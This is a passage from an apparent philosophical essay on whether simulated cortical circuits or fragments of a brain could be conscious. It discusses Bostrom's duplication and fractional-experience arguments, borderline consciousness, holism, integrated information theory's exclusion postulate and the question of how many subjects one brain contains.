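Each time the program builds the model, it produces a network with a specific set of connections between neurons. Some possible piece of cortex might be wired in exactly that way. But to be an isomorph at the level of neurons, its cells would also have to follow the model's rules, with fixed synapses, identical thresholds and the same simple way of summing inputs. Real cortical cells don't follow these rules. *A layered microcircuit model of somatosensory cortex with three interneuron types* removes some of the difference by adding synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use, and more kinds of inhibitory cell.

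If a laboratory grew tissue that followed the simple rules and had the right wiring, the transfer argument would apply to the tissue and the chip, but it wouldn't show that either had experience. Every system is isomorphic to some possible system, if only an exact duplicate of itself, so the possibility of such a match is not evidence of experience.

Nobody has shown that an isolated square millimetre of cortex has conscious experience. Timofeev and colleagues isolated two larger areas of cortex, and even the smaller one, which was 60 times that size, was mostly quiet. A single patch also has no global workspace and lacks the loop between visual areas that Kozuch's version of recurrent processing theory requires. Integrated information theory might count the tissue as conscious, but it would not necessarily count a chip that copies the tissue as conscious.

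Neuromorphic hardware can also run networks based on actual wiring diagrams. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes models at three scales, based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* and run on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. The study suggests that storing and routing the connections may limit such simulations more than the number of neurons does. We can ask whether each unit in these models matches a particular neuron in an animal, which we can't ask about the Potjans–Diesmann model. But a wiring diagram doesn't specify the rules the neurons follow, so the worm models have the same problem as the fly emulations.

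### Noise in place of a brain

The microcircuit model fires irregularly, somewhat like the cortex of an awake animal, only with enough background input. That input partly makes up for the kind of input loss that probably causes slow waves in a disconnected hemisphere.

The constant input current provides the right amount of stimulation but carries no information. Boundary inputs from a recording would at least reflect what the rest of the brain was doing at the time. The current is like the input that is always 0 in the first four-unit example, except that it is high enough to keep the neurons firing. It also never depends on what the circuit does, because nothing outside the model responds to the circuit's output.

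Even if the model had the same wiring as a patch of someone's visual cortex, it would probably not be in the state that the patch is in when the person sees red. At best, its state would match that of a patch receiving meaningless noise from the rest of the brain.

In one experiment, Potjans and Diesmann gave the model a more meaningful signal by making 902 simulated thalamic neurons fire faster for 10 milliseconds. Activity rose first in layers 4 and 6, where the thalamic connections arrive, and then in layers 5 and 2/3. Activity in all the layers returned to normal before the last of the extra spikes arrived. The model therefore responds to input in an orderly way, but this brief response is very different from the sustained, brain-wide activity that global workspace theory requires.

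### Joining many copies

If the cortex does repeat one circuit, then the more alike its patches are, the more their different roles must depend on where their inputs come from and where their outputs go. Seeing and hearing would then differ mainly because of connections that a single microcircuit leaves out. Building a cortex from copies of the circuit would require reproducing those connections too.

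Senk and colleagues distinguish two ways to enlarge the model, one of which is to make a single area wider. This would produce a larger sheet of cortex, but no new kinds of connection to other areas. Adding neurons also doesn't necessarily lead to new findings. eLife's reviewers thought that a much smaller part of the rat model in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* would probably have produced the same results.

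The other way is to connect patches from different areas, as researchers have done for 32 areas of the macaque's visual system. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* does this for one human hemisphere, representing each area with a square millimetre of cortex. The model partly reproduces the firing statistics of single neurons and the correlations seen in brain scans, but only if the connections between areas are strong enough.

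This second approach comes closer to a brain, because live feedback from other patches replaces some of the background input. But the human model includes only the cortex of one hemisphere, without a working thalamus or brainstem. Connecting randomly wired patches also doesn't make one good at recognizing faces and another good at planning movements, so the result would still lack the specialized systems that a global workspace needs.

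## What would fragmentary experience be?

A simulated patch of cortex duplicates part of a brain, so one might ask whether it could have part of an experience. "Part of an experience" can mean at least four things, and a partial duplicate would have to meet a different condition for each.

One experience can have fewer contents than another. Someone who watches a film with the sound off, for example, still sees the colours in full. A fragment of a brain would have this kind of experience if it contained everything that some of the brain's experiences require, but not everything the others require. The two boys who were blind in half of the visual field after a hemispherotomy come close to being a real example.

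An experience can also be fainter or less differentiated, like a voice in another room or a shape in fog. If a fragment supported experience but had fewer or less distinct states than a whole brain, its experience could be like this. For example, a visual area whose neurons could only be on or off might support just a few shades of colour.

It might also be indeterminate whether a fragment has any experience, just as it is indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This would be so if the fragment had some of what experience depends on, but there was no fact about whether it had enough. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee distinguishes this from cases where we merely don't know. A coma patient may be definitely conscious or definitely unconscious even if no one can tell which, and the same may be true of an organoid.

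Finally, there could be a fraction of an experience. If two people have the same pain, there is twice as much pain as if only one of them does, although neither feels it more strongly. Half an experience would feel like a whole one, but there would be less of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that this is possible, but on his argument the fraction depends on how reliable a system's parts are, not on how much of a brain it includes.

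These meanings don't correspond one-to-one with the ways a copy can be incomplete. Leaving out some regions might remove only some contents of experience, but leaving out the brainstem might remove experience altogether. Simplifying neurons might make experience fainter, or it might have no effect if the simplified neurons keep every feature that matters.

### Does consciousness come in degrees?

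According to IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, perceiving the world is one kind of consciousness, and perception certainly comes in degrees. The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees about perception in The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), but holds that experience is all or nothing. A patient may be barely awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, yet there is definitely something it is like to be barely awake. On this view, a fragment's experience could be very poor, but the fragment would either have experience or not.

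Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* describes the same intuition using a light, which is still definitely on when it is dim. Lee thinks this familiar metaphor conflates two things. The light stands for subjectivity, Lee's term for whatever makes an entity feel some way at all, and the illuminated room stands for phenomenal character, the way it feels. A fragment with fewer contents wouldn't necessarily have less subjectivity, just as removing furniture from a room doesn't darken it.

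A fragment with fainter or simpler experiences would not be a borderline case of consciousness. Lee points out that trees vary in height and number of leaves, but no tree is more of a tree than another. Subjectivity might still come in degrees, as mass does, but it is always determinate whether an object has any mass. So someone could accept degrees of consciousness and still deny that there are borderline cases.

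Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, defend the phrase "more conscious than" as meaningful, though some philosophers consider it confused. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees, though we can't be sure until we know which theory is true. On a workspace theory, Lee compares the workspace to the light in a room and its contents to things in the room. A fragment with a complete workspace but only one sense would then experience less but be just as conscious. A fragment with a weaker workspace might be less conscious, even if the red it experienced was just as bright.

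### Does copying a brain create a second experience?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) begins with two whole brains in physically identical states. The principle of organizational invariance implies that their experiences are qualitatively identical, but does not determine how many experiences there are. Bostrom argues that there are two, a thesis he calls Duplication. The alternative, Unification, is that there is only one.

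Bostrom points out that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. The universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere already. Under Unification, we could then never cause any new pain.

Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin even if it is really 2.7. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because far more observers get that reading if it is correct. But under Unification, a thousand identical observations would amount to one experience, so the correct reading would be no more common among experiences than the wrong one.

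Perhaps the most persuasive objection to Unification is how strange it would be. Whether your brain produced any experience tonight could depend on whether a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in the same state. Bostrom found only one defender of Unification, Zuboff, who wrote the scattered brain story.

To see when the second experience begins, Bostrom assumes that computers can run conscious minds and imagines one that does. He splits its copper wires lengthwise in stages. First he imagines a plane running along the middle of each wire, with no current crossing it. Then he inserts a thin insulator along the plane, and finally moves the two halves far apart. He splits the logic gates and memory in the same way, which leaves two computers running the same program.

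According to Bostrom, the duplication happens when the insulator goes in. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half can respond independently to its own inputs. But no current was crossing between the halves, so the insulator doesn't change what the computer actually does. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that unused connections can't affect experience has to say that the second experience begins at some other point.

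### What happens if only part of a circuit is doubled?

In Bostrom's Case 1, an engineer insulates the computer's components one at a time. At first, each doubled gate's two outputs merge before they reach the next gate. Bostrom thinks this duplicates no experience, because a single gate's operation is far too simple to produce one. The engineer then doubles longer stretches of the circuit, so the two copies run separately for longer before they merge.

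Bostrom thinks that parts of the stream of experience begin to exist twice once a doubled stretch of the circuit is large enough and stays separate for long enough. For instance, there might be two experiences of colour, each complete, but only one of sound. The second stream starts with few contents and gains more as the engineer doubles more of the circuit.

Bostrom's test for whether a doubled segment counts is whether it would have generated experience "if this segment had existed on its own". For fragments, that is the question we are trying to answer. Case 1 implies that if one isolated visual area has an experience, two such areas have two experiences, but it gives no reason to think that even one area has any.

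In a related case, Bostrom writes that an insulated part duplicates whatever experience "(if any)" it would have produced by itself, leaving open that it would have produced none. Still, the picture of a steadily growing second stream assumes that larger segments have larger shares of the original experience. If global workspace theory is true, doubling every sensory area would duplicate no experience unless the engineer also doubled the workspace.

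The doubled segment still receives its usual boundary inputs, so to apply the test we would also have to imagine the segment alone but with those inputs, like a piece of cortex fed by a recording.

### How could there be 0.85 of a mind?

In Case 2, the engineer inserts a very thin insulator through the whole circuit at once and gradually thickens it. Bostrom models each point of imperfect insulation as a device that lets a signal cross with probability $P$. When $P = 1$ there is effectively no insulation, and when $P = 0$ the two halves are completely separate.

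If the devices settle into position before the program starts and then stay there, some parts of the circuit have insulation and others don't, which is Case 1 again. If they reset constantly and $P$ is high, signals usually cross in many places and keep the halves working as one. Very occasionally, though, every device will by chance block its signals for the entire run, and the halves will never interact. Bostrom suggests that a real implementation of a program requires some reliability. Since reliability is a matter of degree, duplication might be too.

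The same problem arises with a single computer made of unreliable parts. Suppose it runs the conscious program and, by luck, every output is correct. Bostrom distinguishes three ways this could happen:

- Each gate has a reliable core that chance could have disabled, but didn't. The computer really ran the program.
- Chance disabled some gates, but their random outputs happened to be right. The computer only mimicked the program.
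- The gates are probabilistic by nature. For example, an AND gate gives the right output 99% of the time, whatever its inputs.

With gates of the last kind, a run of 1,000 operations would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts, since $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.000043$. In such a run every gate works, though none was certain to. If we keep making the gates more random, the machine's outputs eventually have nothing to do with its inputs, and it no longer implements the program at all.

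Bostrom concludes that as randomness increases, the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the same, so a machine might have, say, 0.85 of a mind. If a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, it would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, as there is when one of two people in pain recovers. He rules out the loss of only some contents of experience, because the randomness affects every part of the program equally. He also finds it implausible that all experience would vanish at some exact level of randomness.

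The figure of 0.85 is only an illustration, since Bostrom gives no formula for getting from reliability to quantity. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, note that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. Bostrom accepts that we could instead call it indeterminate whether the machine implements the program, but he replies that fractions could then make our concept of a mind more precise. However, adopting fractions to make a vague concept precise wouldn't show that there was already 0.85 of a mind before we adopted them.

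Even if Bostrom is right, his argument doesn't imply that half a brain would have half a mind, because its neurons could be as reliable as before. A noisy chip that copied a small piece of cortex might have a fraction of an experience, but so might a noisy copy of a whole brain. Living neurons are noisy too, so it isn't clear why an ordinary person should count as having exactly one experience.

Bostrom also applies the idea to Joe, the half-silicon man in the fading qualia argument. Chalmers imagines Joe seeing pink instead of red. In Searle's version, a man in Joe's position realizes that he is going blind while his own voice reports a red object. Bostrom suggests that there might instead be less of the same red experience. Its character wouldn't change, so Joe wouldn't be failing to notice a change. Bostrom says this undermines one argument for organizational invariance but doesn't show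 that the principle is false.

Mogensen objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how the series of neuron replacements ends. Either the character of the experience never changes, in which case the all-silicon brain is conscious, or it stays the same until the final neuron is replaced, when a vivid experience vanishes in one step. Bostrom could answer that the final step removes only a tiny quantity of experience. A more serious problem is that in his own cases the quantity falls because the parts become less reliable, while Chalmers's chips work just like the neurons they replace, so Bostrom's examples don't explain why silicon alone would reduce the quantity.

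### Removing one neuron at a time

Suppose a surgeon removes the neurons from a conscious person's brain one at a time until none remain. The person's experience can decline without the strangeness of Joe's case. It must be gone by the end, but it could disappear in several ways.

Gradual loss is an incomplete answer. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine Marcel, who tastes a madeleine, feels warm tea in his mouth and remembers his days in Combray. If he loses the taste and the warmth, he is still one subject with fewer experiences, not a third of a subject. His memory could then fade from a detailed bedroom to a vague glow, and there would still be something it was like to be him. However gradually his experience declines, it must end either with a jump from some experience to none or with a period in which it is indeterminate whether any is left.

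A sudden loss needn't be mysterious if the brain's activity collapses. Mogensen discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in which $H$ is how vivid an experience is and $L$ represents the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. Apart from $H = 0$, the stable solution is

$$H^2 = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4L}}{2}.$$

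When $L = 0$, vividness is 1. It falls to about 0.85 when $L = -0.2$ and about 0.71 when $L = -0.25$. Below $L = -0.25$, the equation's only solution is $H = 0$. Removing neurons would therefore dim the experience slightly until one more removal extinguished it. When $L$ is between −0.25 and 0, both the vivid state and $H = 0$ are stable, so one fragment could have vivid experience while another with the same number of active neurons had none, depending on the state each started in.

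Sebastián and Martínez offered the model as a reply to the fading qualia argument. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think experience follows such an equation. He adds that vividness still passes through every value on its way to zero, and that the model doesn't establish whether this happens quickly. The first objection is weaker when neurons are removed than when they are replaced, because removing them could make the brain's activity collapse, for example by preventing ignition in a global workspace.

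Mogensen describes another way for a vivid experience to end abruptly. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as yellow until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might degrade without changing the experience's content, until the basis could no longer support any content.

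This comparison suggests that it matters which neurons the surgeon removes. Removing them evenly across the brain might be like pressing more lightly, so that the person would keep a full range of experiences until nearly the end. Removing whole regions is more like deleting words. Without "yellow", the sentence still describes Teru's socks but not their colour.

### Can the number of subjects be indeterminate?

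Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that somewhere in a series like the surgeon's there will be cases that are neither determinately conscious nor determinately unconscious. In such a case, it would be indeterminate whether there was anything it was like at all. This is different from having an experience with vague contents. Someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing a definite number of speckles, but there is still definitely something it is like to picture it.

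He sees only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, or there are borderline cases. Few people accept that nothing is conscious. Saying that every particle is conscious avoids the problem only if every scattered collection of particles also counts as a conscious system. That leaves a sharp line or borderline cases.

Schwitzgebel rejects the sharp line because most theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information. Integrated information theory is an exception, since its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find its sharp lines implausible because a tiny physical difference could then change the number of subjects enormously.

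Ignition in a healthy brain usually seems clear-cut, because activity tends to spread widely once it passes a threshold. Schwitzgebel notes, however, that researchers sometimes record activity between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he compares ordinary ignition to a basketball going through a hoop, which people rarely dispute. He thinks a system with a different architecture might often ignite only partially. A damaged or simplified copy of a brain could be such a system.

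Schwitzgebel and Nelson extend the argument to the number of subjects. They use "subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that someone has together, as Marcel has the warmth and the taste. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 supports no subject and a workspace of size 2,000 supports exactly one. If the number rises steadily with size, a workspace of size 1,500 might support half a subject. Or it might be indeterminate whether it supports none or one, with no further fact about how much of a subject it supports. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that one of these is possible, and they report that people usually find indeterminacy easier to accept than fractions.

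Many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that borderline experience is impossible. It is hard to picture, because any experience we imagine, however faint, is definitely an experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine a borderline case contradicts itself, since we would have to imagine the one definite way it feels to be something that has no definite way of feeling. Our failure to imagine such a case is therefore weak evidence against it. The argument for borderline experience still depends on consciousness having a graded physical basis, as most theories imply.

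The number of subjects could also be indeterminate between one and two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe two alien brains that each have a million experiences of their own and share just one, the faint sound of a distant motor. There seem to be two subjects here. If the brains instead shared a million experiences and differed only in a green dot at one edge of vision and a red dot at the other, there would seem to be one slightly disunified subject. If the brains gradually fused from the first case into the second, there would be no obvious point at which two subjects became one.

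Cutting the connections between a person's hemispheres one at a time might produce the same series in reverse. But the example assumes that experiences can overlap without all belonging together. The green dot and the red dot would each have to be experienced together with the shared experiences, but not with each other. Many philosophers deny that this is possible.

### Does each part of experience have its own part of the brain?

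Mogensen's reply to the fading qualia argument assumes that the parts of an experience do not each have their own part of the brain, although the removal series is easiest to picture if they do.

Mogensen suggests that an experience might be a single pattern of activity across the brain, and that the pattern might have to consist of brain activity. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this with slowly replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, but he never has a dull pink one.

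This reply faces a problem if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. If the rest of Joe's brain could support his other experiences by itself, he would lose his visual experience without noticing, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds implausible. Mogensen therefore adopts neural holism. On this view, the parts of the pattern that represent sights or sounds produce experience only as parts of a larger pattern that binds activity across the brain into one coherent representation.

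To see what this implies for fragments, suppose a toy brain has separate modules for vision, hearing and touch, each with 100 neurons, and a hub of 100 neurons that binds their activity together.

| Neurons removed | Neurons left | Experience if each module is enough alone | Experience if modules need the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | Sight, sound, touch | Sight, sound, touch |
| Vision module | 300 | Sound, touch | Sound, touch |
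| Hub | 300 | Sight, sound, touch | None |
| All except the vision module | 100 | Sight | None |

Removing the vision module has the same effect on both views. Mogensen makes a similar point about people blinded by damage to the visual cortex. The rest of the brain still forms a coherent pattern without visual information, so holism doesn't imply that they lose their other experiences. But if the modules need the hub, removing the hub ends all experience while leaving every sensory neuron in place. In that case, the vision module also has no experience by itself, even though removing it takes away only sight. So we can't infer what a fragment experiences from what the rest of the brain loses without it.

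Holism also changes the conclusion to draw from Bostrom's Case 1. Doubling the vision module would not add a second experience of sight, because the module wouldn't produce one on its own.

Mogensen gives two main reasons to accept holism. It explains why a person's experiences at any moment seem to belong to one overall experience, and it fits well with global workspace theory. Chalmers accepts a version of holism, at least about experience itself. The main evidence against holism comes from local theories like Lamme's. Mogensen points out that if Lamme is right, people might have experiences they can't report, which would weaken the fading qualia argument in a different way.

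## Is experience additive over subsystems?

Mogensen's neural holism implies that a vision module can contribute sight to a person's experience without having any sight of its own. If so, a person's experience isn't the sum of what the parts of the brain would experience separately.

Whether experience is additive can depend on whether we add up its contents, the number of subjects, or the amount of experience. Suppose one person watches a sunset while another, in a different town, hears a siren. There are two subjects and more experience than if there were only one, but nobody sees the sunset and hears the siren together. If one person does both, the contents combine, but there is still only one subject.

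### Adding up from zero

Let $Q(X)$ be the amount of experience in a system $X$. Amounts are additive if, for any two parts that don't overlap,

$$Q(X \text{ and } Y \text{ together}) = Q(X) + Q(Y).$$

If additivity holds at every scale, we can keep dividing a brain until we reach its neurons, and $Q$ for the brain is the sum of 86 billion terms, one for each neuron. A single neuron presumably has no experience, so every term is zero and so is the total, which means that nobody has any experience.

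A line can have length even though each of its points has none, because it has infinitely many points. But a brain has a finite number of neurons, so if experience is additive and each neuron has none, the total is zero.

We therefore have to give single neurons some experience or deny that amounts add up within a connected system. The first option has odd results. If all neurons had the same amount, the cerebellum would have about four-fifths of a person's experience, and people born without one would lack most of the usual amount. We could assign almost none to cerebellar neurons, but the formula would still leave out the connections between neurons. If a neuron's share depended only on its own activity, the neurons in Zuboff's scattered baths would have as much experience in total as the brain they came from.

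We can allow for connections by adding a term:

$$Q(X \text{ and } Y \text{ together}) = Q(X) + Q(Y) + I(X, Y).$$

Here $I$ depends on how $X$ and $Y$ affect each other, and it can be positive or negative. If single neurons have no experience, all of a brain's experience comes from terms like $I$. Conversation is similar, since one person alone has no conversation and neither do a hundred people in separate rooms.

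A much weaker thesis is that $I$ is zero whenever $X$ and $Y$ are causally separate. We rely on this when we assume that there is more pain when two people are in pain than when one is, and Bostrom's Duplication thesis extends it to brains in identical states. The weaker thesis is compatible with individual neurons having no experience. In that case, it implies that 86 billion isolated neurons have none in total, but implies nothing about the same neurons once they are connected.

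### Building blocks or a single field?

In *Consciousness* (2000), John Searle distinguishes two models of a person's experience at a given moment. On the **building-block model**, that experience consists of smaller experiences, such as the sight of red and the taste of coffee, each with its own neural correlate. Zeki and Bartels provide the clearest example, because they think the brain joins together microconsciousnesses, which are experiences that are already conscious.

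On the **unified-field model**, which Searle prefers, the brain produces a single field of experience rather than separate blocks, and seeing red is a change in that field. Searle imagines waking from dreamless sleep in a completely dark room. You feel the bed and the covers and very little else, but you are conscious. He calls this state basal consciousness. When you turn on the light, the existing field takes new forms, which are your visual experiences.

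The two models make different predictions about an unconscious patient whose brain otherwise works normally. If someone triggered the correlate of seeing red, the building-block model implies that the patient would experience red and nothing else. Searle doubts this, because he thinks a brain must already be conscious before it can experience red. Studies of binocular rivalry can't settle the matter, because their participants are already conscious. The same is true of studies of blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 correctly guess what is in front of them while denying that they see it.

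Fragments are more likely to have experiences on the building-block model than on the unified-field model. On the building-block model, a colour area in the right state would experience colour, and adding a hearing area would add sound. On the unified-field model, neither area would experience anything, even if we connected them. Searle expects the field to depend on large-scale activity in the thalamus and cortex, so a fragment would need enough of that system to produce basal consciousness. Connecting a sensory area could then add something to the field. The same area could therefore contribute a lot to one fragment and nothing to another.

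In *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures*, Bayne (2007) makes the distinction more precise. On the building-block model, the minimal neural correlates of a person's various experiences have no parts in common, whereas on the unified-field model they all share a component. Bayne doesn't think introspection or conceptual analysis can decide between the models, but he gives several reasons to prefer the unified-field model.

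One reason is that experiences are unified. If the brain first made separate experiences and then joined them, we would expect the joining to fail occasionally and leave a person with an "orphaned" experience. Bayne knows of no condition like this. But an experience cut off from a person's other experiences would probably be cut off from speech too, so we might not notice it. G.K., the patient whose face area was active when he reported no face, could be an example. Bayne assumes that patients like G.K. don't experience the stimuli they fail to report, though he takes seriously Block's suggestion that they might.

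Bayne also points out that people usually lose and regain consciousness as a whole, not one sense at a time. Dreaming likewise replaces all of waking experience at once. Sights, feelings and bodily sensations also compete for a limited capacity, whereas independent blocks of experience should each have their own limit.

These facts are good evidence that our experiences depend on something they share, but weaker evidence that this shared thing is part of the experiences themselves. Bayne acknowledges that a defender of the building-block view could treat it as only a causal condition for them, like a power station whose failure stops every appliance in a house at once.

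Bayne proposes that experience requires a loop between the cortex and the thalamus. The cortical part makes one experience different from another, and the thalamic part binds them together. Neither is enough alone, since Bayne holds that a field with no contents isn't an experience. A face area and a thalamus in the right kind of loop might therefore experience a face. A hemisphere without its thalamic connections would experience nothing, which fits the sleep-like activity that Colombo and colleagues found after hemispherotomy.

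### How many subjects could one brain contain?

As Chalmers points out, any system that implements a complex computation also implements many simpler ones. In the four-unit example, we can treat A and B as a system with input from D, or B, C and D as a system with input from A. Each unit can be in the system or out of it, so four units have $2^4 - 1 = 15$ non-empty subsets, and $n$ units have $2^n - 1$. For 86 billion neurons, that number has about 26 billion digits.

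Most of these subsets are poor candidates for experience, since a few hundred neurons scattered across a brain barely affect one another. The difficult cases are subsets that contain nearly the whole brain, such as the 86 billion that each leave out exactly one neuron. Suppose a surgeon removed one of your neurons and a device supplied the signals it would have sent. The rest of your brain would surely still have experience. It receives the same signals while the neuron is still there, so organizational invariance implies that it has the same experience then too. That seems to put at least 86 billion subjects in your head.

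One reply is that all these systems share a single experience, just as two overlapping stretches of motorway can contain the same traffic jam. Organizational invariance allows this reply because it implies only that the experiences are qualitatively identical.

According to the essay *counting consciousnesses* (2022), all the overlapping brains in one head count as one for practical purposes, because they control the same body and always move together. The essay then asks whether their consciousnesses are distinct, which matters to anyone who wants to minimize the number of suffering beings.

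It is natural to say that systems differing by one neuron share an experience. This is less natural for a hemisphere and the whole brain, because the hemisphere leaves out so much that its experience might be quite different from the person's.

### Excluding all but one

The version of integrated information theory that Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published in 2014 avoids this multiplication of subjects with an exclusion postulate. Under this postulate, only the system with the most integrated information (Φ) in a set of overlapping systems is conscious, so the smaller systems inside it and the larger systems around it have no experience of their own.

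Φ is hard to calculate because the computing time grows faster than exponentially with the number of components (Michel and Lau 2020, *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*). A simpler score is enough to show how the rule works, though unlike Φ it ignores the states of the units. A system's score is the smallest total strength of the links that must be cut to split it in two.

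Suppose a link of strength 5 joins A and B, and another joins C and D. Four weaker links, each of strength 2, join the two pairs: A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. All the links run in both directions. The easiest way to split the whole system is to separate the pairs, which means cutting all four weak links, so the whole system scores 8. We then cut the weak links one at a time:

| Weak links left | Score of ABCD | Score of AB and of CD | Conscious under exclusion |
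|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 each | ABCD |
| 3 | 6 | 5 each | ABCD |
| 2 | 4 | 5 each | AB and CD |
| 1 | 2 | 5 each | AB and CD |
| 0 | 0 | 5 each | AB and CD |

No other combination of units ever scores more than 4. The first cut leaves one subject. The second brings the score of ABCD below that of the pairs, so ABCD stops being conscious and AB and CD both become conscious. The second cut therefore adds a subject without changing anything inside either pair. If the score also measures the amount of experience, the total has risen from 6 to 10.

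Tononi and Christof Koch accept this kind of result for real brains. They expect that if someone gradually weakened the fibres between the hemispheres, one mind would at some point suddenly split into two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this kind of sharp line implausible.

Exclusion also conflicts with organizational invariance. Suppose we isolate a copy of AB and play it a recording of the signals that AB received as part of the whole system. The copy follows the same rules and goes through the same states as the original AB. But exclusion implies that the copy is conscious, whereas the original AB was not.

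The theory is otherwise close to the principle. According to Michel and Lau, it implies that the same causal structure produces the same experience whether in a brain or in Swiss cheese. But the physical parts themselves must have that causal structure, so a digital computer could simulate a brain faithfully and still, in words they quote from Tononi and Koch, "experience next to nothing".

Michel and Lau distinguish this strong theory from the weaker claim that integrated information is a useful marker of consciousness. Results like those from the perturbational complexity index support the weaker claim, but other theories, such as global workspace theory, can explain them too, so these results give little reason to accept the exclusion postulate.

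### Accepting overlapping subjects

The philosopher Luke Roelofs accepts that subjects can contain other subjects. In a review of Roelofs's book, Leidenhag describes the opposite view, that one subject can't consist of several, as almost universally accepted in Western philosophy of mind.

In *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs applies the idea to the brain's hemispheres. Each might have some of the person's experiences and lack others, even though all of them are closely unified in the whole person. Roelofs calls the relation that unifies them "phenomenal binding", but admits that this is only a label for something nobody yet understands.

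Roelofs goes much further in *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* (2019) and accepts indefinitely many overlapping subjects. The argument resembles one by the philosopher David Lewis, who held that any collection of things makes up a whole, even the front half of a trout and the rear half of a turkey. A line between conscious and non-conscious collections of things would have to be sharp or fuzzy. A sharp line seems arbitrary. Roelofs argues that a fuzzy line makes sense only for properties that aren't fundamental, takes consciousness to be fundamental, and so concludes that there is no line.

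According to the review *Combining Minds*, this view avoids sudden jumps and strange indeterminacies, but people who think a mind needs functional integration won't accept it. Organizational invariance gives no reason to accept it either, because a random collection of neurons doesn't have the same organization as anything we know to be conscious.

The claim about hemispheres has much better support, since people with only one working hemisphere are conscious. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a hemisphere in an intact brain receives different signals than a lone one does and might depend on the other hemisphere.

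### Hidden subjects and expected numbers

*Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?* (Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, 2022) considers whether a brain contains subjects whose experiences the person can't access or report. The first premise of the argument it examines is that some neural subsystems would be conscious if they operated in isolation. The second is that any such subsystem is also conscious when it is part of a larger conscious system. Organizational invariance supports the second premise only if the isolated subsystem receives the same signals and is in the same states as it would be in the brain.

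The question has attracted interest partly because of its moral implications. A human brain has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken's. If there were one subject for every 220 million neurons, a chicken would have one and a person about 400. Even someone who gave each premise only a 20% chance of being true would expect about 17 subjects per person, because

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 400 + 0.96 \times 1 \approx 17.$$

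Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. If we also assume a 20% chance that there is one subject for every 10,000 neurons, the expected number rises to about 68,800 per person. These calculations treat the brain as a set of separate blocks and add up their subjects.

Fischer and colleagues assign very low probabilities to the claims behind this argument. Standard functionalism ties consciousness to how a system's states relate to the senses, to behaviour and to one another, so it doesn't imply that having enough neurons makes a system conscious. A block of human cortex may have as many neurons as a fruit fly, but it evolved to make a small contribution to a person's behaviour, so it is very unlikely to be organized like a fly's brain.

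They also warn against treating a correlate of consciousness as a definition. Recurrent processing may reliably accompany people's reports of experience, but it doesn't follow that everything with feedback, even electrons that influence one another, is conscious.

St. Jules had earlier pointed out a difficulty for the other side. If information becomes conscious when it reaches systems across the whole brain, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also become conscious by reaching all the parts of one subsystem. The small network argument, that many theories imply consciousness in a few neurons, raises a similar problem.

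The functionalist reply is convincing for blocks the size of a fly's brain, but it doesn't apply to hemispheres, because a hemisphere still connected to the brainstem and body can do most of what a person does. Even if both hemispheres were conscious, though, that would add two subjects, not 68,800.

Rethink Priorities' *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds* puts the chance that a split-brain patient contains several subjects at no more than 10%, and the chance that an octopus has a mind for each arm and another for its head at no more than 2.5%. By contrast, Crummett's *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (2022) argues that ordinary adults may well contain conscious subjects that aren't responsible for some or all of what the person chooses to do.

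### Panpsychism and the combination problem

Panpsychism is roughly the view that mind exists throughout nature, including in its smallest parts. It offers a way out of the dilemma about neurons, because the parts being added together already have some experience. Many of its defenders are also motivated by the fact that physics describes what particles do but not what they are like in themselves. They suggest that this inner nature involves experience.

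But even if the amounts add up, it isn't clear how billions of tiny subjects could make one person. Philosophers call this the combination problem. In William James's classic illustration from 1890, twelve men are each told one word of a sentence. Each man thinks of his word as hard as he can, but nobody thinks the whole sentence, however closely they stand together.

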